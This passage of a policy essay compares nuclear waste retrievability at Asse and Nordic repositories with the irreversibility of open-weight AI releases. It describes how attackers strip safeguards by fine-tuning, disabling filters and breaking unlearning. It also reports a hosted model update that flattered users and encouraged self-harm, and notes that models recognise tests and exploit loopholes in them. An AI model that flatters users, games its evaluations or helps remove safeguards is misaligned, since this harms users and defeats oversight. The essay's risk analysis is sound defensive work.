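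### The retrieval plan in 2026

BGE cannot use the existing mine to retrieve the waste, because the tunnels alongside the chambers are too badly damaged. It plans to sink a new shaft, Asse 5, and dig a separate retrieval mine in the salt to the east. Remote-controlled machines would then break into the chambers, secure the ceilings and grip the drums. Workers would package the waste inside airlocks and send it up the new shaft to a treatment plant and a storage facility.

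For years BGE planned to start retrieving the waste in 2033. It dropped that date in April 2026, explaining in *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026) that the underground work has to wait for the shaft. The dates below come from that announcement and from the government's June answer to a parliamentary question, *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

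| Target date | Step |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Apply to retrieve the intermediate-level waste at 511 metres |
| Early 2029 | Apply to retrieve the waste at 725 metres |
| 2031 | Clear the site for the new shaft |
| Early 2033 | Apply for the treatment plant and store |
| Early 2034 | Apply for the retrieval mine |
| 2039 | Have the hoist in the new shaft ready |
| No date | Retrieve the first drum |

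The government's list has no date for an application covering the 750-metre level, where eleven of the thirteen chambers are.

BGE has finished the preliminary planning, chosen the place for the shaft and bought the land for it. It is also testing an excavator and several kinds of drum gripper. In June 2025 it submitted the first licence application, which covers the shaft and its connection to the old mine (BGE 2025). The state ministry that has to decide on the application calls it incomplete and says that all the documents needed to examine it are missing (Niedersächsisches Umweltministerium, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*).

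Even looking at the waste took years. In 2018, BGE applied to lower a camera into the chamber with the intermediate-level drums, through a spare hole left over from the 1970s. It got a permit in July 2022, installed a new air filter to meet the permit's conditions, and looked inside in November 2025. Most of the drums were intact, although some were dented and pieces of the ceiling had fallen on them. The chamber's volume was 9,150 cubic metres, compared with the roughly 7,000 BGE had assumed. Radiation at the top of the heap was 167 millisieverts an hour, so a person standing there would reach the annual limit for radiation workers, 20 millisieverts, in about seven minutes.

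The store has run into local opposition. BGE has bought about half the land it needs for the store and treatment plant. A farmer used a right of first refusal to buy some of the rest. An association of landowners voted against selling in May 2024, mainly because many members did not want a store in their village. BGE had even offered to pay a penalty if anyone ever put waste from elsewhere in the store. Expropriation is not currently an option.

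For decades, BGE and its predecessors caught most of the brine on a plastic sheet 658 metres down, above most of the waste. The flow there began to fall in 2022 and stopped in October 2024, and the brine went deeper, towards the chambers. On the way it picked up mercury from the old backfill, and one of the two companies under contract to take the brine refused to accept any more. BGE dug through 1,200 cubic metres of gravel to look for the source and in March 2026 found a crack from which it now collects about 12.5 cubic metres a day. It has prepared for emergency inflows of up to 500 cubic metres a day but has nowhere to send that much brine. It has looked into the Elbe, the North Sea and a long list of mines and storage caverns, but has found no one who would allow the brine to be sent there.

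### What it costs

BGE estimated that preparing to start retrieval in 2033 would cost about 4.7 billion euros, give or take 30 per cent, or roughly 37,000 euros a drum. This includes keeping the mine open and taking emergency precautions, but not the retrieval itself. The government says it cannot estimate the total until the planning is more detailed.

Delay is expensive too, because BGE has to keep an unstable mine safe for as long as the waste is in it. The project cost 191 million euros in 2025, and BGE has budgeted 269 million for 2026. Six more years at the 2025 rate would add over 1.1 billion. The money comes from the federal budget, so taxpayers are paying for a retrieval that nobody had set money aside for. Söderberg expected the same to happen with a late retrieval in Sweden.

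### Whether retrieval would do more harm than good

BGE has a plan in case it loses control of the brine. It would fill some of the waste chambers and other remaining spaces, flood the mine with magnesium chloride solution and seal the shafts, leaving the waste inside. This is close to what the research institute originally wanted to do. BGE therefore had to calculate what would happen if the drums stayed, and the results give critics of retrieval their best argument.

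In calculations presented in April 2026, the highest dose to people living nearby would be about 20 microsieverts a year, some 2,500 years from now, if BGE had completed all its emergency measures. That is about one per cent of what people in Germany receive from natural sources. During the retrieval, the public may legally receive up to 300 microsieverts a year from the mine, the treatment plant and the store together. Someone who received that much for 30 years would accumulate 9 millisieverts, compared with 1.6 for someone who lived for 80 years at the peak of the calculated leak.

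This comparison makes retrieval look worse than it should, because 300 microsieverts is a limit and the real dose should be lower. The government expects workers to receive no significant doses from the work inside the chambers, because machines will do it. People will still have to pack the waste and repair contaminated machines. The government told the Bundestag that their doses would stay within the limits, but it gave no estimate of their combined dose. Workers could also be hurt in mining accidents, and they would take that risk for the benefit of people who may live thousands of years from now. The NEA says that anyone who retrieves more than a few packages should have to justify the radiation hazard, as for any other nuclear activity. That justification is hard to judge at Asse without an estimate of the workers' combined dose.

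However, the case for leaving the waste depends on emergency measures that are still incomplete. By spring 2026, BGE had built 50 of the 84 concrete barriers it wants inside the mine. Lautsch (2023), in *Stand der Stilllegung und Risiken der Rückholung*, put the space still to be filled at 235,000 cubic metres, after 413,000 cubic metres of concrete had gone in. When BGE repeated the calculation with the measures only partly finished, the peak dose rose to 450 microsieverts a year and came after about 800 years. Over 80 years, that adds up to 36 millisieverts. The Swedish limit for a repository corresponds to about 14 microsieverts a year, which even the result with complete measures would exceed.

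The models are also still changing. In 2025, one calculation gave a peak dose of 8 microsieverts after 6,600 years, mostly from the chamber of intermediate-level waste. The 2026 calculation gave a higher and earlier peak, with nearly every chamber contributing about equally. Retrieving only the 1,300 most radioactive drums, an obvious compromise, therefore looked worthwhile on the 2025 figures but would achieve much less on the 2026 figures. BGE says that its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and that it will replace some with realistic ones, so the calculated dose may well fall again.

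The government maintains that retrieval is the safest solution. The calculations suggest that finishing the barriers and filling should come first, because these reduce the dose by a factor of more than 20 whether or not the drums are retrieved. BGE already requires the precautions to be in place before retrieval begins. If they are, the remaining benefit of retrieval may be small compared with its cost and risks. But this conclusion relies on a model of how water will move through a collapsing salt mine for thousands of years, and earlier confident predictions about water in this mine were wrong.

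### How much of this applies to a KBS-3 repository

Asse is very weak evidence of how likely a KBS-3 repository is to fail. Its operators took over a worn-out mine, investigated it poorly and filled it with waste drums that were not designed for long-term containment, none of which is true of Onkalo or Forsmark.

Retrieval would also be easier from KBS-3, because much of the difficulty at Asse comes from heaps of drums under collapsing ceilings. Other difficulties would arise almost anywhere. A Swedish government that wanted its fuel back in 2100 would, like Germany, need a surface store that some community would accept, and then another repository. Germany has no repository for the Asse waste, because the Konrad mine, which it is converting for low- and intermediate-level waste, is not licensed to take it.

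A retrievability rule in 1967 would have helped somewhat. An operator required to get the drums out again could hardly have tipped them down a slope, and it would have had to think about access and money. But the rule would not have kept the water out. A requirement to prove passive safety would probably have done more, because an honest attempt to meet it would have had to address the thin salt and the flooded mine next door. This supports the Nordic view that the safety case should come first.

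Asse also shows the limits of that view, because the people running it believed the site was safe and learned otherwise only because the mine was still open. Onkalo and Forsmark will also stay open for decades, but noticing a fault in that time may not be enough. At Asse, twenty years passed between the discovery of the brine and the political decision to replace the operator. The operator spent much of that time preparing to close the mine with the waste inside.

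## Open-weight AI releases and the safeguards they rely on

The drums at Asse are still in 13 known chambers, but copies of a published AI model could be anywhere. Users of an open-weight model receive its weights, or trained parameters, and can run it on their own computers without the developer's help or knowledge, whereas users of a hosted model send their questions to the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

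### What a release makes irrevocable

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies people already had.

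A developer that releases a model's weights can also no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards as weaknesses emerge, or control who has access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers that host their models often run separate filters on questions and answers. An open-weight developer can publish such filters along with the model, but users can switch them off.

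Users can also remove a model's built-in refusals by training it further. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models already exist in versions with the safeguards disabled, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some open models hardly refuse anything even without further training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hazardous cybersecurity and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

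The developer also finds out less about what goes wrong. Researchers have tried to trace copies by hiding marks in a model's weights or output, but Casper and colleagues note that common modifications can make marks in the output undetectable. The developer might therefore never hear about misuse it would have noticed on its own servers.

An open-weight release makes the model permanently available, but the danger it poses can still change. The danger may fall as companies fix the software flaws that the model can exploit, or rise as people find better ways to use the model. The developer has to judge both effects before the release, using the evidence available then.

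### Testing what a modified copy could do

A developer learns little about an open release by testing only the version it plans to publish, because a determined attacker will modify the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares unreleased modified versions of gpt-oss with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open models from three Chinese developers.

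OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. A model at the "High" level in biology would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and on none of the cybersecurity tests. On a separate set of biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average.

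The modified model was generally more capable in biology than the other open models, but not by much. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already freely available. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the modified model did not reach High in either field.

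OpenAI's tests of its modified gpt-oss are good evidence about what most attackers could have done with the model in August 2025, because few of them could match OpenAI's training methods. The comparison with other open models is weaker evidence because OpenAI did not modify those models in the same way. It therefore probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do.

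Wallace and colleagues also say that they may not have reached the model's full capability, because their training data was limited and they gave the model only simple tools. The developer of a hosted model could repeat the test every year and withdraw the model if the results got worse. OpenAI could repeat the test for gpt-oss too, but it could do little about a bad result, because an attacker in 2030 will still be able to use the same weights with whatever tools exist by then. How much this matters depends on how far below High the model was, and the o3 comparison gives only a rough idea of that.

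### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. This should last longer than a trained refusal, because a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words) of text. One model got all the text. For others, the researchers removed documents that might teach hazardous biology. They searched every document for terms on a list and passed those with fewer than two, which was over 90 per cent. In the strictest version, they dropped the rest. In another, for the last phase of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used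 for training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one, and did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. When the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text covering the missing material, the protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps. That was more than ten times as long as earlier defences, which developers add after the main training.

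The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, so a model with a search tool could presumably look up some of what the filter removed. An additional defence made this harder, but no combination of defences they tried withstood every attack. They also point out that a person who can find the text can read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for simple facts than for a long project where the difficulty is combining many sources.

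It is also unclear how well filtering works in large models. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model knew about as much biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. Halving the data may remove too little, because a model may well learn a fact from half the documents that contain it. This suggests that a developer's report of filtering tells us very little unless it also states how much data was removed and what effect this had. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of training steps may cost an attacker little, so nobody yet knows whether a model that takes that long to retrain is a real obstacle.

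In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied the approach to hacking in a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot had noticed that its models became better at exploiting software flaws with further training, although it had not set out to teach them this (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed security-related material from two of the later stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. It then measured the effect with its own test, which requires a model to exploit real flaws in widely used software. The scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

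| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal had a real effect, since the released model failed twice as many tasks as the other version. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and an attacker who can try several targets would hardly notice the difference between 81 and 90.5 per cent. Anyone who trained the released model further on security material might also raise its score.

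Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. A model can write good programs without knowing how to grow a virus, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. The Kimi result suggests that removing explicit security material does not solve the problem, and removing programming material as well would ruin the product.

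### Delayed and staged release

Casper and colleagues also describe staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access to a model, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the weights. The developer can learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, although some developers may have done it without reporting it.

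Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. That left twelve days to discover misuse, which is a short time. Moonshot had also promised the weights by that date in its first announcement on the Kimi website, before the public had used the model. A trial period protects people only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release, and a public deadline makes cancelling harder.

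Developers could in theory extend the trial by keeping part of a model on their own servers, or by encrypting it so that nobody can run it without them. The first method is slow, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the withheld part. The encryption methods that Casper and colleagues reviewed work only on models with tens of millions of parameters.

A developer can also delay an open-weight release until hosted models with similar abilities have been public for some time. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open models as preparation time, because defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable open model. Several groups have estimated this gap by finding how long ago the best public hosted model had an open model's current score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group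 Epoch AI in October 2026, used this method, and Epoch AI had earlier made a similar estimate for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general scores on 3 December.

| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
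| Epoch AI, first half of 2026 | Best open models | General | About 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General | 177 days |

The figures differ partly because the tests and models differ, and they also depend on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap grew to 93 days only because a month passed. As Raschka points out, developers may also have had models with these scores in private before releasing them, so the company with the best hosted model may have had longer to prepare than everyone else.

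Moonshot has made this kind of delay a rule. According to Maier, it does not want its open models to advance what AI can do in hacking, and it says that K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders cannot check this because the comparison uses Moonshot's own test. Raschka's figure of 64 days cannot confirm or refute it either, because that figure is for general ability, not hacking.

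A gap of three to seven months is useful to a large software company that can fix a flaw and send its users the update within days, but much less useful to a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates. The gap also helps only if defenders use the hosted models during that time, which a developer publishing weights cannot ensure.

### The case for openness

These weaknesses are a reason not to publish weights, but open weights also help safety research. AISI, which warns about the risks, uses them for some of its own. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internals and see what happens when they change them, without needing the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent researchers to do safety work on a model close to the best of its time.

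Open models also make people less dependent on a few companies. A hospital or government can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer. AISI adds that a provider cannot change or discontinue an open model once somebody is using it. This benefit and the risk both arise because a release cannot be undone, so a developer who found a way to recall dangerous copies could also take the model away from everyone else.

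Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with this independence. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves using a model that works on their phones without a signal. A small model is enough for the farmers, so a limit that applied only to the most capable models would not affect them.

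Competition lowers prices too. A long hacking test that cost AISI about $85 with a hosted model from Anthropic would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices help small firms look for flaws in their own software, but they also help attackers. Moonshot argues that the benefit to defenders matters because open models let teams check old programs that rarely get a security review.

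The argument that open release allows outside scrutiny is good but incomplete. Outsiders can test an open model as much as they like, including for faults its developer missed. But in Mozilla's analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none included the full description of training data required by the usual definition of open source. So although researchers can test whether a model can provide dangerous information, they usually cannot check what its developer removed from the training data.

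### Marginal risk

The argument from marginal risk is that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another protects nobody, since the first cannot be withdrawn. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. Moonshot could also make it for K3.1 Pro, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher on its hacking test.

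The argument depends on what the release is compared with. A hosted model with similar abilities is a poor comparison, because its developer can monitor and ban users. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) compared the right things when he argued in June that open models had made it pointless to restrict Claude Mythos, a hosted Anthropic model known for its hacking skills. But AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time of testing, was only about as good as hosted models from before Mythos, so Uren's argument was somewhat premature.

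By October, a stronger open model, GLM-5.3, was available. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that it had reached the level of Mythos and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release. He had concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. After a wave of critical software flaws and reported attacks, he still largely stood by this view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

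A month or two without a disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weak evidence about the long run, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an attacker used an open model, a hosted one or neither.

More generally, small additions accumulate. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to 5 points higher on Moonshot's test than the best open model so far. Starting from Kimi K3's 33 per cent, ten releases could bring the score to 83 per cent, and each developer could truthfully say that its model had added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The marginal argument is a good reason not to blame one developer for what others have already released, but the level they have reached together may still be unacceptable.

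### Rules, company frameworks and safety cases

According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Some laws require evidence about a model's risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, but not if they are in this class. A voluntary code of practice under the Act asks developers to explain to the regulator, before release, why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. Both laws cover open and hosted models, but neither requires stronger evidence for open releases, which nobody can withdraw.

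Company frameworks can go further. OpenAI says a rigorous assessment of an open release should test a reasonable range of ways an attacker could modify the model, and its study of gpt-oss did this. The study compared the results with a fixed level of danger as well as with other open models. Moonshot's stated principle is purely relative, so the company could publish a model with any level of hacking ability if hosted models had been ahead for long enough.

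Most developers have reported less than either company. Of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined, six came with at least a brief statement about removing unsafe data, and only gpt-oss came with published tests of modified copies. The survey covers releases up to October 2025 and counts only what developers published, so some may have run tests without reporting them.

It is not clear that anyone has published a full safety case for an open release. The gpt-oss study contains much of the evidence such a case would need. But Wallace and colleagues say they did not aim to settle the model's overall level of risk, and that OpenAI also considered other factors in deciding to release it, such as who might misuse the model and how. Readers can therefore check what OpenAI measured, but not the whole argument from those measurements to the decision to release the model.

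## How far the repository reasoning applies to open-weight releases

The Nordic argument does not apply directly to open-weight releases. Finland dropped its general duty to keep spent fuel retrievable, and Sweden never had one, but each country will keep its fuel in one known place, where people can still dig for it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to retrieve them, because the copies go to computers that nobody has a list of.

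### Contained and dispersed hazards

The NEA points out that keeping waste together in a limited volume makes it easier to retrieve at every stage of a repository's life. Some retrievability is therefore a by-product of containment, the repository's main purpose. The US Environmental Protection Agency treated retrievability as added assurance that the waste would stay contained, because waste that people can still retrieve cannot have dispersed.

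At the Saltsjöbaden seminar, González of the IAEA compared contained waste with the fallout from nuclear weapons tests. According to KASAM, he said that 541 atmospheric tests had released more than 2,000 exabecquerels of fission products, which nobody can collect. (An exabecquerel is a billion billion radioactive decays a second.) He put the solid waste from nuclear power reactors at around 10,000 exabecquerels, all of it contained. The two totals consist of different substances, so their ratio is a poor guide to their relative danger. González complained that people argued at length about retrieving the contained waste when a comparable amount had already gone into the environment. Governments could only stop testing and try to limit people's exposure to the fallout.

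Published weights are more like fallout than spent fuel. They are worse than fallout in one way, because every copy of a model is complete, whereas fallout thins out as it spreads. But fallout irradiates people without anyone's help, while a model does nothing until somebody runs it. Running one can be expensive. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, for Kimi K3.

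Casper and colleagues say that steps like taking a model off the main download sites can make it much less accessible, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that determined people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open releases "one-directional". A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot turn a published model back into a hosted one.

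Other writers on AI have also drawn on nuclear experience, often with reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals based on power-plant regulation, liability law and incident reporting. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) compares safeguards added after training with the external safety devices of early reactors, and argues that developers should instead build good values into a model from the start. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for advanced AI, cites a 2004 NEA report on handling uncertainty in safety cases. Applying the argument about retrieval to open weights goes a step further, and the reasoning below is inferred from the two fields, not established in either.

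### What a remedy is worth

The value of being able to undo something is roughly the chance that it fails, times the chance that somebody notices in time, times the chance that the remedy then works, times the harm the remedy avoids, minus the downsides of keeping the remedy available.

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each failure does 1,000 units of harm if nobody stops it, so the three cases differ only in the other factors.

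| | Closed repository | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of noticing in time | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that the remedy works | 50% | 90% | 2% |
| Value of the remedy before costs | 0.5 | 144 | 1.6 |
| Cost of keeping it available | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Net value of the remedy | 0.4 | 134 | 0.6 |
| Expected harm that remains | 9.5 | 56 | 198.4 |

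The hosted model has the most valuable remedy because all three chances are fairly high. Its developer can limit a customer's use or discontinue the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

Retrieval is worth little as a remedy for the repository, mainly because failure is unlikely and, after closure, hard to notice. It is still worth having because KBS-3 provides it with very little extra burden. Suppose the operator kept the tunnels open for longer. This might raise the chance of noticing a fault to 30 per cent and the chance of successful retrieval to 90 per cent, but add 20 units of drawbacks through upkeep and a higher risk of abandonment. The remedy would then bring only 2.7 units of benefit, which illustrates the case against open tunnels.

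That result depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance of failure. If the safety case were wrong and the real chance were 10 per cent, the open tunnels would bring 27 units of benefit. Subtracting the same 20 leaves a net gain of 7, compared with 4.9 from the ordinary closed repository. So someone who distrusts the safety case can reasonably want easier access, even if they agree on everything else.

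The result for the open-weight model depends on whether the remedy works. Publishing the weights reduces the chance that it works from 90 per cent to 2 per cent, and better monitoring cannot make up for that. Even if somebody noticed every failure in time, the remedy would be worth only 4 units before costs.

The net value of the remedy is therefore below one unit for both the repository and the open model, but the repository leaves less than 10 units of expected harm and the open model nearly 200. A low value for the remedy is reassuring only when it results from a low chance of failure. For the open model to leave no more expected harm than the hosted one, its chance of failure would have to fall from 20 per cent to below 6 per cent. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence before an open release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly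 concludes that irreversibility makes everything developers do before release more important.

A supporter of open release could accept all this but dispute the 10 units for the hosted model, which cover monitoring and staff but not what people lose because they cannot download the model, such as privacy, independence from the host and some kinds of research. If those losses exceeded about 133 units, publishing would be the better choice even on these numbers. Hosting would also avoid much less harm if an equally capable model were already public.

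The table also leaves out the value of waiting. *Metis AI* (2026) describes how the economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the option to act differently later has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. A 1969 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which the NEA quotes, said that, other things being equal, reversibility should count as a major benefit and irreversibility as a major drawback.

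Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings 250 units of benefit and has a 20 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. Publishing at once is worth 50 units on average. If the developer hosts the model for a year first, it might lose 30 units of the benefit but, if the model is dangerous, have an 80 per cent chance of finding out and cancelling the release. The average result is then about 145 units, ignoring any harm done during the trial year. The gain comes entirely from being willing to cancel, because a developer that would publish whatever it found would only lose the 30 units.

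### Limits set in advance

Relying on passive safety is reasonable only if there are good reasons to think failure is unlikely. In Sweden, one of these reasons is a one-in-a-million risk limit that existed before SKB applied for its licence, so SKB could not adjust it to fit its results.

Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, say nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They propose considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-equipped attacker could make it do, and how much harm society could withstand. Under their proposal, a release is unacceptable when the first three factors together exceed what society can withstand. They also think the limit on acceptable capability should be lower for open models than for hosted ones.

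They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each of these. That may be the most anyone can do at present, but a developer that wants to publish will find an overall judgement easier to satisfy than a numerical limit. Countries also differ in how much harm they can absorb, and the weights reach all of them. The Swedish limit protects the most exposed group, and a rule for open weights would similarly have to consider the least prepared countries, even if the developer's own country could cope.

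A developer or regulator could set a narrower limit now, such as a maximum score for a maliciously modified copy on a fixed set of tests, announced before training ends. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) asks for concrete, testable criteria and says that developers should not release a model if they cannot release it safely. A maximum score would limit what the model can do, not the harm it causes. SSM can convert a radiation dose into a risk of cancer, but nobody can reliably convert a test score into expected harm.

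### Barriers that back each other up

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority requires several barriers and advises applicants to analyse some failures regardless of how likely they are, partly to show how much each barrier contributes. OpenAI's tests of modified copies of gpt-oss served a similar purpose by showing how dangerous the model was without its refusals.

An open model can have several safeguards too, but one attacker can often defeat most of them. The attacker can switch off the filters, and can undo the safety training by fine-tuning the model on a few harmful examples. Tse and colleagues report that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken some of the best methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering the training data lasts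 longer, but it is not a complete defence either.

A failure can also spread further with an open-weight model than in a repository. A failed weld at Forsmark may let water reach one canister out of 6,000. But if one skilled team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, people without that skill can download the modified version. Tse and colleagues therefore warn against judging each group of potential attackers separately.

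The closest counterparts to the rock are defenses outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and software companies can repair flaws before attackers use them. These measures work whichever model an attacker has, so they still offer protection if a model's safeguards fail. But they are not passive like the rock, because people have to keep carrying them out.

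### Decades of study

Researchers studied much the same materials for over thirty years before SKB applied for a licence. No developer can study a particular model for that long before publishing it, because the model would be obsolete by then.

Researchers can still accumulate knowledge about methods that developers use on successive models, much as SKB developed a method before choosing a site. But the results may carry over less well between models, as the mixed record of filtering suggests. Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer might therefore learn less from another year of testing than SKB would from another year of measuring copper.

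An open release may need less study than a repository because the developer may not have to predict as far ahead. Sweden's radiation safety authority (SSM) requires a repository's safety analysis to cover at least 10,000 years. If a model adds to the danger for only five years, the developer only has to be right about it for those five years. But the developer has to predict what people will do, which may be harder than predicting what rock will do, even over a much shorter period.

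### A regulator able to refuse

SSM and STUK can each still block the next stage of their country's repository, whereas the European and Californian AI rules do not require developers to get a regulator's approval before publishing model weights.

According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, a hosted model, and approve access customer by customer. This would not work for open weights, since the first customer could pass them on to everyone else.

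A licensing rule for weights would raise legal questions in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Anthropic and Nvidia have opposed blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). One can oppose such bans and still want a regulator that can refuse a particular release, just as STUK had the power to refuse Posiva without banning repositories.

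The harder problem is that a national regulator can only refuse developers within its reach. Finland could judge Onkalo without waiting for other countries, but a model published in one country is soon available in others. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right points. A country could therefore have a regulator able to refuse open releases, but it would protect people much less than STUK does unless other countries had one too.

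### Steps and stopping points

The NEA recommends deciding at planned points whether to continue or go back, using criteria agreed beforehand. This approach suits a repository because it fills slowly. If Posiva stopped after its first year of disposal, less than 2 per cent of Finland's fuel would be underground.

A developer cannot publish a model's weights in portions like this, because the first person to download them has the whole model. Any decision to stop therefore has to come before publication. Z.AI allowed for this to some extent with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But a model can complete an evaluation without passing it, and the process would be more convincing if Z.AI had announced beforehand which results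 would stop the release.

The steps also have to last long enough. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before capable attackers get an equivalent model and before the weights come out. If *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders do this, *a* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *t* is the length of the trial in years, the chance is:

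*d* / (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*)*t*))

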